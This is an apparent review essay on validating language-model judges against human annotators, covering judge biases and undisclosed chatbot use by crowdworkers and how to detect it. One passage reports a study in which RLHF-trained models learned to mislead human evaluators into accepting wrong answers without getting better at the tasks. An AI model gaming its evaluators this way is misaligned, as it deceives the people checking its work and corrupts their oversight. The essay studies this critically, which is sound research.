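In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2025) had GPT-4 repeat 27 annotation tasks from recent social science articles. The 11 datasets were password-protected, so the answers were probably not in GPT-4's training data, as they can be with public benchmarks. GPT-4's labels were generally good, but their quality varied significantly between tasks, even within one dataset, and tuning the prompts did not fix all the bad cases. A model judge may therefore do well on one question about a set of texts but badly on another.

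The variation has persisted through several generations of models since GPT-4, and some of it comes from the tasks. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three doctoral students (its authors) and 13 models released between May 2024 and April 2026 labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The students worked independently, using the same codebooks as the models. Agreement among the students, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric.

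| | Seven tasks with higher human agreement | Seven tasks with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between models and people (without Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models' agreement with one person where the other two agree | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| The same where the other two disagree | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Models agreed less with human raters on tasks where the raters disagreed more with each other. Within each task, models also did worse on the texts that raters disagreed about. Clearer rules helped both people and models. Rewriting one codebook raised agreement among the human raters from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models came close to that level, but two small models from 2024 did worse with the longer instructions.

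The study also recruited 165 crowdworkers. For each task, they labelled the 10 texts on which the models agreed most and the 10 on which the models agreed least. The crowdworkers agreed with the three students less than the models did. This comparison does not include the coders who made the original datasets, and the students had no training on the tasks, so a trained team would probably have set a higher standard. GPT-5.5 helped draft the codebooks, which might have made them easier for models to apply, though the main results held for three studies with their original codebooks.

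Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to measure how much of a model's error the task itself causes. Two new annotators label a small sample with the model's instructions, and the method compares both with the reference labels. If people make an error of a given size on a share *h* of items and the model on a share *m*, the part of *m* that the method blames on the task is

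m × h / (h + m)

With *h* at 20% and *m* at 30%, this attributes 12 points of error to the task and 18 to the model. The formula is rough. It uses only the total error rates, so it doesn't reflect whether people and the model erred on the same items. It also attributes half of the model's errors to the model even when the two error rates are equal.

### Judging research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

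Before discussion, researchers from different discussion pairs preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that a researcher held with "strong" confidence after discussion. The team then kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher with strong confidence had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often a proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals, with that researcher's preference as the reference label.

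The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, compared with an estimated 77% for people. The team calculated the human estimate by drawing a score for each proposal from a researcher in the other discussion pair and counting how often the proposal with the higher score was also the labelled one. On the 50 pairs where a single outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement with the labels was 83%.

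With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Fable 5 scored only narrowly above chance, and the other models, which scored as low as about 41%, were not distinguishable from chance. The human figure applies only to pairs that someone found easy to separate, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of research judgement in general.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the 60% come from the same runs, the model agreed with the researchers on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues' explanation is that the models misapplied the rubric. It told raters not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models' written justifications relied on this 42% of the time for same-question pairs, compared with 5% for the others.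 Removing the question improved the models' accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 points. That is only about three pairs, but it suggests that misapplying the rubric explains part of the gap.

One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 had used few tokens and had no web search. On this view, neither the researchers nor the model gave a considered opinion. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and did better with more reasoning. Baig and colleagues report that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

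### The alternative annotator test

There is no set pass mark for model judges, so Calderon and colleagues test whether a model agrees with a group of annotators about as well as one of the group's own members does. The test needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items.

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, count how many of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the model, and how many gave the same label as the person left out.
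3. Calculate the share of items on which the model fits the others at least as well as that person does, and the share on which the person fits at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because the model is cheaper. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. If the model's share is still significantly higher, the model wins against that person.
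6. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance matters a great deal, as the blind annotators from the copying example show. Suppose three of them grade 100 answers as pass or fail. Each is right 80% of the time, the model is right 70% of the time, and all errors are independent. Leave out one person. On average the model fits the other two better on 10 answers, the person fits them better on 16, and the remaining 74 are ties. The shares are

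model: (10 + 74) / 100 = 0.84

person: (16 + 74) / 100 = 0.90

If the annotators are experts, the allowance lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70. The model is 14 points above that, nearly three times the standard error of about 5 points, so it wins the comparison. The same calculation applies to the other two annotators, so the model passes. If the annotators are crowdworkers, the model is only 4 points above the threshold and fails. A model that makes 50% more errors than the experts can therefore officially replace them. Accepting the extra errors may be sensible when experts are expensive, but readers who see only that a judge "passed" won't know that someone chose to accept them.

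The test also assumes that the other annotators are collectively a good guide to the right label. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their measure always gives the majority's answer (or the average, for numeric scores). A judge therefore scores better by repeating the majority's mistake than by correcting it. They also warn that weak annotators with low agreement can make a model look good, and ask researchers to report how much their annotators agree.

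Finally, people have to label the answers without seeing the model's labels. If the same three people copy the model's label 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, the model agrees with the other two better than the person left out does on about 6 answers in 100, and the person left out agrees with them better on almost none. The model would then usually win even with no allowance, although it is right only 70% of the time.

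The original experiments tested six models from 2024. With some form of prompting, at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets. Results were less uniform when the tasks were broken down. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on questions about colour but struggled with those about asymmetry and irregular borders.

### A newer version and its results

Calderon and colleagues' test requires the same people to label every item, which crowdworkers rarely do. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), who include all three designers of that test, drop this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. The new test draws three human labels for each item, then forms a mixed panel by replacing one of them at random with the model's label. It compares agreement within the human and mixed panels, usually by alpha, and repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The model passes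 if the mixed panel's disagreement is reliably less than 10% higher than the human panel's.

In the example above, the three blind annotators have an alpha of about 0.36, so the mixed panel must stay above

0.36 − 0.1 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.296

With the 70% model on the panel, alpha falls to about 0.28, and the model fails the new test. The new test is stricter here than the old one with its expert allowance. But it protects no better against copying, which would give an alpha of 0.73 for the human panel and 0.81 for the mixed panel.

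Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Some models couldn't process every kind of material, so there were 201 combinations of model and dataset. The models passed in 71 of these (35%) with standard step-by-step prompting, and in 95 (47%) with each model's best prompting technique. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one technique. Results varied even more between datasets than between models.

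| Dataset | Alpha among people | Highest alpha with a model on the panel | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 0.72 | 0.79 | all |
| Flickr8k-Expert (image captions) | 0.87 | 0.85 | none |
| Persuasion | 0.31 | 0.18 | none |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.61 | none |

The Loneliness items in the last row are evidence against the view that models mostly have trouble where people do. People agreed almost perfectly on these items, and every model lowered that agreement sharply. The pattern in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* may hold for most similar tasks, but project teams can't infer from high human agreement that a model will do well.

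One image dataset, CIFAR-10H, has known answers, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's verdicts. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. This is good support for using the test on a simple factual task, but weaker support for using it on judgments such as whether a reply is persuasive or a joke is ironic.

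Passing the test means very little when human raters hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, because the permitted loss grows with human disagreement. Omar and colleagues recommend a human alpha of at least 0.2. Their datasets of preferences between generated videos and between synthetic voices had alphas of 0.04 and 0.01, so replacing a person there loses little only because the human raters agreed so little with each other.

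He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replace one annotator at a time with a model and test whether the panel's agreement neither rises nor falls much. The model passed on film ratings but not on the truthfulness of political statements. A model can fail because the sample is too small, so failure doesn't prove that it differs from the human annotators. The test also penalises a model that raises agreement, which makes sense in a study of how opinions vary but not in one meant to find the most reliable label.

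### Position, length and self-preference

Model judges also make systematic errors unrelated to the quality of the outputs they compare. The easiest to measure is position bias. On *TASTE*, swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points.

Averaging over both orders stops either answer from benefiting from its position, but it doesn't make a poor judge reliable. When Baig and colleagues did this, the models whose preferences shifted most with the order still tended to score worst. A large shift probably means that the judge can barely tell which answer is better and relies on the order instead.

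Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer may be more useful. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that models learned to prefer length from human feedback, which often rewarded it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues describe an early experiment in which they lengthened answers by adding reworded copies of list items already in them. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%. Those models are long obsolete, but the test still works on new judges because the padding adds length without adding information.

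A judge's preference for its own outputs is even harder to establish. In the same work, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and for Claude-v1 the difference was about 25%. Zheng and colleagues thought they had too little data to tell whether this was bias. A judge can favour its own answers because they are good, so a test needs human or factual labels that show when they are not. *TASTE* can't test for this preference, because a single model wrote all the proposals. Projects usually reduce the risk by using a judge from a different developer than the system under test, though models trained on similar data may have similar preferences.

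Chehbouni and colleagues also cite work by Hu and colleagues in which model judges often departed from the prompt's definition of a quality such as fluency and confused it with other qualities such as relevance. Swapping the order of answers would not reveal this, but comparing the judge's scores on different criteria might. Scores that always rise and fall together suggest that the judge is grading one general impression.

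### People swayed by confident or persuasive answers

All these comparisons treat human ratings as the standard, but people have biases too. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write answers that varied in assertiveness. Raters trusted the assertive ones more and were less likely to notice factual errors in them. Raters also gave factual accuracy too little weight in their overall preference scores.

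Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the effects of training models on human feedback. People had between three and ten minutes to decide whether answers to reading questions and programming tasks were correct. Training did not make the models better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks.

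Both studies used outdated models, and a short time limit makes people easier to fool. But the weakness persists with newer models. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, described in the previous section, people who saw a model's reasoning or its candidate answers did worse on the items the model got wrong.

When a confident tone sways human raters, a validation study can misjudge the model judge. A judge swayed by the same tone will agree with the raters more often even though both are wrong, while a better judge that checks the facts will get a lower score. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by people and models limits every test that relies on human labels. In their simulation of one such bias, the test still passed worse models less than 5% of the time, but real shared biases need not resemble the simulated one. If some of the answers can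 be checked, a project can add items with known errors to the sample and see whether the raters and the judge catch them. Wen and colleagues used this method to distinguish persuasion from correctness.

### Criteria that change during grading

Even careful raters may change their standards as they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade model outputs while setting up automatic checks. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also led them to add criteria for unexpected kinds of failure and reinterpret existing ones. This is the criteria drift mentioned in the first section. Shankar and colleagues concluded that people can't fully settle some criteria before seeing outputs.

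If a human rater changes the grading rule partway through, a model judge that follows the final rule will be marked wrong on some of the earlier answers. Suppose a rater grades 200 answers and changes the rule after the first 50, and the two rules give different labels on a fifth of the answers. A judge that applied the final rule perfectly would disagree with about 10 of the early labels and score 95%. The loss is small here, but it would be larger if the rule changed later, and all the disagreements would be on the kind of answer that made the rater reconsider.

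Researchers in the later *TASTE* study also changed their scores, some because discussion revealed that they had misread a proposal and others because they reconsidered how well a technique would work. Changing one's mind isn't a fault in itself, and the later standard is often better. The remedy is to regrade the early items once the rubric has settled and to validate the judge on a fresh sample, because a judge that follows the rubric will look more accurate than it is on the items used to write that rubric.

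### Whether models should replace crowdworkers

The best argument for replacement is that a model would replace crowdworkers, not ideal annotators. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, recent models agreed with the three students about as well as the students agreed with one another, but the crowdworkers did not. In the Google DeepMind experiment on fact-checking, even a model from 2024 was right more often than the majority vote of the crowdworkers. Models don't tire, and they receive the full codebook with every item. Omar and colleagues found that putting a model on the panel raised agreement in 49 of the 71 cases where the model passed. Some crowdworkers also hand their work to a chatbot, in which case the people running the project are already using a model without knowing which one or how it was prompted.

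However, several crowdworkers can label the same item, and some of their errors cancel out. If five people are each right 75% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. In practice people share errors, so the gain is smaller, as it was in the DeepMind experiment. Asking one model five times gives no such benefit when it has misread the codebook. The more serious objection to model judges is that a misreading applies to the whole dataset and pushes every result the same way, so a larger sample won't average it out.

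Using a model as the rater also gives researchers more ways to get the result they want. Xu, Liu and colleagues cite a replication of 37 annotation tasks from 21 social science studies, in which a few rewordings of the prompt could make any result statistically significant. A model can also pass a comparison with human raters by matching the majority. Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group of annotators with different views, and a model that matched the larger group passed at high rates even though it didn't reflect the smaller group's views. They suggest testing the model separately against each group whose views matter to the study.

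The evidence supports replacing crowdworkers with models on tasks with a clear codebook, where a recent model has passed a test against blind labels from people who know the subject. It doesn't support replacement by default. Even with their best prompts, the models failed in more than half of the combinations Omar and colleagues tested, and neither a model's general ability nor the level of human agreement reliably predicted which ones. The newer test often needs only about 100 items. Labeling each three times takes 300 labels, 1% of the 30,000 needed to label 10,000 items three times. A pass applies only to that model, prompt and task, so a project that changes any of them has to test again.

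## Surveys and reports of undisclosed AI use by annotators

Every test in the previous section depends on labels that people made themselves. But an annotator working from home can paste an item into a chatbot and submit its answer, which the project will record as a human judgement. This has the same effect as copying a suggested label, except that nobody running the project knows a model was involved.

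This can distort the validation of a model judge. In the earlier example of two blind annotators, the model agreed with each of them on 62% of items. If a third of the "human" labels secretly came from that same model, the measured agreement would be

2/3 × 0.62 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.75

and the judge would look better without having improved. A third is roughly what the first studies of crowdworkers found, although those studies looked at writing rather than labelling.

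### Estimates from writing tasks

The best-known early estimate comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around 1 June 2023, they paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts in about 100 words. They had human summaries of the same abstracts from a 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed. They trained a small classifier to tell these from ChatGPT's summaries, then ran it on the 46 new ones. The classifier rated 21 of the 46 (46%) as more likely than not to be ChatGPT's, including 15 (33%) with a probability of at least 98%.

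The often-quoted range of 33% to 46% comes from two cut-offs and leaves out sampling error. With so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals together run from 20% to 61%. The classifier seems sound for this task, since it was right on 97% of test summaries whose abstracts it had not seen in training and labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. The researchers chose the task because it is tedious for people and easy for ChatGPT, so AI use was probably less common in most other crowd work at the time.

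In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task on Prolific, a platform that many researchers use, and estimated that 33% to 35% of 168 workers used a language model. On 23 July 2023, they randomly assigned 720 workers to nine groups to test ways of preventing this. They asked some workers indirectly for human answers and asked others directly not to use AI. For some groups, they also made AI harder to use by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copying and pasting. The table gives the estimated share of workers who used AI anyway.

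| | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either hurdle cut AI use by almost half. The direct request alone seems to have changed what people admitted more than what they did. Estimated use fell from 27.6% to 24.0%, which could easily be chance, but the share who admitted using ChatGPT in a follow-up survey fell from 15.8% to 3.0%. Across all nine groups, 31 workers left strong evidence of AI use, by finishing implausibly fast or pasting in stray pieces of ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 admitted it. A project that forbids AI and then asks its annotators whether they complied will probably be told that they did, even if they didn't.

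The direct request also made the summaries slightly worse, as they included fewer of the abstract's essential terms. The journal version, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, suggests that people became wary of reusing the abstract's wording. It also notes that chatbots had since learned to read images and that some tools could send them selected text without copying, so both hurdles are probably weaker now. Researchers still use such precautions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* disabled copying and pasting for its crowdworkers and added several checks for bots.

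### Why later estimates differ

In a survey of users of the Prolific platform, 34% said they had used language models to help them answer open-ended questions (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025, *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*). *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), an article from Stanford's business school, reports that the team surveyed about 800 people and promised that admitting AI use would not affect their eligibility for future studies. According to the article, about a quarter said they used AI sometimes, and fewer than 10% very frequently. The 34% is therefore the share of people who had ever used AI this way, and the share of answers written with AI may be much lower.

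*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* recorded the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025 to check their answers for AI use. The researchers flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of the answer, then checked each case by hand. About 9% had submitted text that they could not have typed, despite measures to deter this. Some of them may have pasted from a source other than a chatbot, and the method misses people who read a chatbot's answer on their phone and type it in, so the true rate of AI use could be higher or lower than 9%.

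The flagged participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. A project that keeps only its highest-scoring annotators could therefore end up selecting people who use chatbots.

In all these studies, a person still took part. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) separates such partial use from full delegation, in which an AI agent completes a study with little or no human oversight. Full delegation seems to be rare so far. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which a detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies. The tool flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk, but these were so poor that old-fashioned scripted bots probably wrote them. The researchers also gave the survey to three chatbots, which did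 better than people on nearly every measure.

Prolific built the tool and paid for the study. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI agents could get through online surveys, objected that outsiders can't check the tool because the company has not released it. The study also used only participants with high approval ratings, so it provides little evidence about the riskiest accounts.

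None of these studies measured how often people hand labelling over to a model. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* ranks tasks with a lot of text as the most exposed to AI use, and supervised or identity-checked work as less exposed. A chatbot saves less effort for someone who only has to click "pass" or "fail" than for someone who has to write 100 words. But grading a long legal answer also takes a lot of reading, which a chatbot can do. AI use is probably less common for quick labels than for summaries or for labels that take ten minutes each.

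### What researchers have noticed

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 100 had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, most often to evaluate model outputs. Forty-four of the 100 had observed AI use in their data.

This figure counts researchers who noticed at least one case, so it does not measure the rate of AI use among workers. It may be too high for the field as a whole, because people who worry about the problem are more likely to answer a survey about it, or too low, because some researchers won't have noticed AI use. Among those with more than five years' crowdsourcing experience, 60% had observed it, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for.

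Twenty-eight of the 44 had noticed an AI-like writing style, and 28 had noticed unusually fast work. Others mentioned answers that were too fluent, had formatting marks in them or closely resembled one another. Only five had used automated detection tools.

Most of these signs disappear when annotators answer by clicking. Researchers can still see when annotators work fast or give similar answers, but labelling projects treat similar answers as good agreement. A survey of researchers who collect labels would probably find that fewer had noticed AI use, even if it were just as common.

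Of the 44, 41 had expected the problem. Thirty-one of them had taken precautions, mostly warnings and attention checks. The other ten had done nothing, and five of those were unsure what to do. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of this survey, which had not asked them to avoid it.

### Contractors who train ChatGPT

Paid contractors also use AI without disclosing it. In September 2026, Cox, a reporter at 404 Media, reported that several people hired to improve OpenAI's models had been dismissed. The report draws on internal documents and anonymous testimony, which support different claims.

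The documents are the stronger evidence. They describe projects with more than 10,000 contractors and forbid those contractors to use AI for their work. Reviewers may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools "are not reliable". They also may not tell colleagues why they suspect them of using AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

The evidence on how often people break the rule comes from the contractors themselves. Cox interviewed three who work on OpenAI projects, and two of them said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said this happens "all the time" and that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Cox reports that reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and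 very fast work. These accounts are good evidence that some contractors use AI and that employers dismiss people for it, but they don't show how often.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to train AI. A Mercor spokesperson told Cox that the company's contracts "strictly prohibit" using language models to complete projects, and that it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. The statement does not include the number of people removed.

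The contractor mentioned in the first section, who chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst, had worked on models for various AI companies. The contractor doubted that these choices made much difference among those of hundreds of other raters. Random choices lower agreement between raters, so a project has some chance of noticing them, but labels from a chatbot may raise agreement.

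### Pay, training and time limits

Some of the reasons people give for using AI have more to do with the job than with dishonesty. The dismissed contractor told Cox that they needed "a little boost" and found no joy in the work. In the Prolific survey that Zulkey describes, the most common reason was needing help to express thoughts, and many users turned to AI when they found the instructions unclear.

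The campaign group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union that represents workers at Google's parent company and its suppliers, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on their working conditions. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. Two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available.

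Two of the findings are directly relevant to label quality. Eighty-seven percent of respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Some employers also assign an estimated time for each task, and more than half of the workers given these estimates said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. If an answer takes ten minutes to check and the estimate allows five, an annotator has to skip part of the work or find a faster way to do it.

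These are workers' opinions, collected by organisations that campaign for them, and the survey did not measure errors in labels. Short time limits may plausibly lead to careless labels and chatbot use, but none of these studies tested this by varying the limits. Low pay is less clearly a cause. Veselovsky and colleagues paid their Mechanical Turk workers about $15 an hour, the same as the median in the union survey, and estimated that at least a third used AI. Higher pay might have reduced this, but they tested only one rate. Beck and colleagues and Jain and colleagues both offered bonuses, but people still relied too much on AI suggestions they were shown, so money alone may not be enough to prevent undisclosed AI use either.

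### Why text detectors can't check a label

AI-text detectors look for statistical patterns in writing, such as word choice and sentence structure. The general-purpose detectors of 2023 were poor. Veselovsky and colleagues found that GPTZero recognised six of ten summaries they had produced with ChatGPT, and they cite a rate of 26% for OpenAI's detector. Some newer tools are probably better. *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*, from the Vienna University of Economics and Business, singles out Pangram.

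Even a good detector needs a passage of text, and a click on "B" or "four stars" looks the same whether a person or a model chose it. A label from a five-option task carries little information, and a careful person will often choose the same option as a model.

Some grading jobs produce text, such as the critiques that contractors write on Project Lily, but a detector can examine only the critique, not the rating. It could flag a contractor who rated the replies honestly and had a chatbot tidy the critique, and miss one who copied a chatbot's rating and wrote the critique in their own words. The chatbot affects the rating only in the second case.

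Records of workers' behaviour help a little in detecting AI use. In the first study by Veselovsky and colleagues, workers often copied the task's instructions, presumably to paste them into ChatGPT. In a labelling task, copying an item's text would be a similar clue. A project that disables copying loses this clue, and neither recording nor disabling copying catches someone who photographs the screen.

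Checking for low agreement won't necessarily catch copied labels either. On a task like the film ratings that He and colleagues tested, where a model could replace a person on the panel, an annotator who copied the model wouldn't stand out from the others.

### Peer prediction

Even if single labels contain no evidence of AI use, a project can look for patterns across many labels. Peer prediction methods score people by how well their answers predict other people's, without using correct answers. The usual versions fail when many people copy the same model, because copiers predict one another very well. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) fix this by counting only the information that annotators share beyond what a model's labels already explain.

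1. The project has a language model label the items, or a sample of them.
2. It groups the items by the model's label. For example, one group contains every comment that the model called harmless.
3. Within a group, it takes an item that the annotator labelled and picks another annotator who labelled the same item. The first annotator gains a point if their labels match.
4. It then picks a different item from the same group that the second annotator labelled. The first annotator loses a point if their label for the original item matches the second annotator's label for this one.
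5. It repeats this for many items and averages the results, giving larger groups more weight.

The fourth step removes agreement that comes from general habits. Two people who call nearly everything harmless will match most of the time even on unrelated comments, so they gain nothing from it. (With more than two possible labels, the method can also count two different labels as a match if they occur together more often than chance.)

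Suppose the model called 100 comments harmless. Two honest annotators disagree with it on some of them. Each calls 20 comments toxic, and 15 of these are the same. On the same comment, they match 90% of the time, because they both say "toxic" on 15 comments and both say "harmless" on 75. On two different comments, they match

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68

of the time. Their score for this group is 0.90 − 0.68 = 0.22. Someone who copies the model calls all 100 comments harmless, and matches an honest annotator 80% of the time whether or not they are looking at the same comment. That gives a score of zero.

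| Pair of annotators | Match on the same comment | Match on different comments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 90% | 68% | 0.22 |
| One honest, one copying the model | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Both copying the model | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One honest, one guessing "toxic" 20% of the time | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| Both copying a different model | 100% | 68% | 0.32 |

Plain agreement would rank the copiers above the honest pair. The new score correctly ranks them below it, except in the last row. There, both annotators copy a model that the project did not use, which labels the same 20 comments toxic for both. The project's own model doesn't account for this agreement, so the score counts it as shared human judgement.

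### What the method assumes

The method needs a set of similar items, annotators who each label several of them, and some items labeled by more than one annotator. Its main assumption is that, once the project has accounted for its model's labels, honest annotators have more in common with each other than copiers have with each other or with honest annotators. The case in the last row of the table violates this assumption.

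Zhang and colleagues prove that honest work earns a higher expected score than simple cheating if the condition holds and the project knows which pairs of labels count as matches. A simple cheater may judge some items properly and copy or guess on others, but does not combine the two on the same item. An annotator who formed an opinion, asked a chatbot and then answered "toxic" if either judgement was "toxic" would not be a simple cheater. To protect against that kind of mixture, the project's model must explain nearly everything that the copiers' labels have in common.

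Zhang and colleagues checked these conditions with five models from 2024 or earlier. The weaker condition held consistently when the project and the copiers used the same model. The stronger one generally failed, because even two separate runs of one model shared something that a third run did not explain. The method is therefore much better suited to catching people who copy to save effort than people who combine their own judgement with a model's, which is the less harmful behaviour.

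### How well it found simulated copiers

Real datasets don't record who cheated, so the team took existing human labels, treated them as honest, and replaced some annotators with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% guessed at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common label. The team used two datasets, one of social media comments that Mechanical Turk workers had judged for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, and one of 10,461 comparisons between two chatbot answers.

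The table shows how well each score separated the original annotators from the cheaters, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance).

| Task | Plain agreement | Dawid-Skene | Peer prediction without the model's labels | Peer prediction with the model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
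| Comparing chatbot answers | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Accounting for the model's labels hardly improved on ordinary peer prediction for the social media comments, but it made a large difference for the chatbot answers. It also made the results more dependable across different mixtures of cheaters. On chatbot answers, the 10th-percentile score was 0.77 for the new method and 0.43 for ordinary peer prediction, which means that in the worst tenth of trials ordinary peer prediction rated cheaters above honest annotators more often than not.

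The project doesn't have to run its model on every item. In most of the tests, labels for half of them were enough to beat ordinary peer prediction. A project that doesn't know which model its annotators might use can calculate the score with several models and keep each annotator's lowest result. This would catch the pair in the last row of the earlier table if their model were among those tried.

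The simulated copiers copied every label, so they may have been easier to catch than real ones. Someone who copies only the hard items will score between an honest annotator and a full copier. The method also has little advantage over older ones such as Dawid-Skene when there are few copiers or when each uses a different model, because the older methods can already pick them out as unusual.

The method's most serious limitation is that it works poorly when the model is too good. It rewards agreement that the model can't explain, and little of that remains if the model grades almost exactly as people do. Honest annotators would then score close to zero, like the copiers. Zhang and colleagues warn that if models clearly surpass people, the remaining agreement may consist of shared human mistakes, which the method would reward. It should work best on tasks where people still catch things that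 models don't detect, which are also the tasks where copied labels do the most damage.

### False accusations

An annotator may score low because they received unusually hard items, worked honestly but badly, or hold a view that few others on the panel share. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, some of the original annotators scored below the average cheater.

Even a fairly accurate test will accuse many innocent people if cheating is uncommon. Suppose that 9% of 1,000 annotators use a chatbot, as in the keystroke study, and that a test catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It flags

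0.8 × 90 = 72 chatbot users

0.1 × 910 = 91 honest annotators

so more than half of the people it accuses have done nothing wrong. If a third of the annotators used a chatbot, the same test would flag about 267 of them and 67 honest people. How much a project can trust an accusation therefore depends on a rate of AI use that it usually doesn't know.

Some researchers already punish annotators on weak evidence. Of the 44 who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen AI use, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment. Most had relied on writing style and speed, but an experienced annotator may be fast, and a person who writes tidy, formal English may sound like a chatbot. OpenAI's rule that reviewers must not explain their suspicions makes some sense, because explanations could help people avoid detection, but it also prevents honest contractors from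 defending themselves.

Such scores are better used to decide whose work to check more closely. A supervisor can ask the annotator to explain a few labels, or add test items with known answers. Velutharambath and colleagues also suggest analysing the data with and without the suspicious answers. If the results stay the same, the project doesn't need to settle who used AI. If they change, it should report both versions, because removing the flagged answers also removes some honest ones.

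### When AI use does no harm

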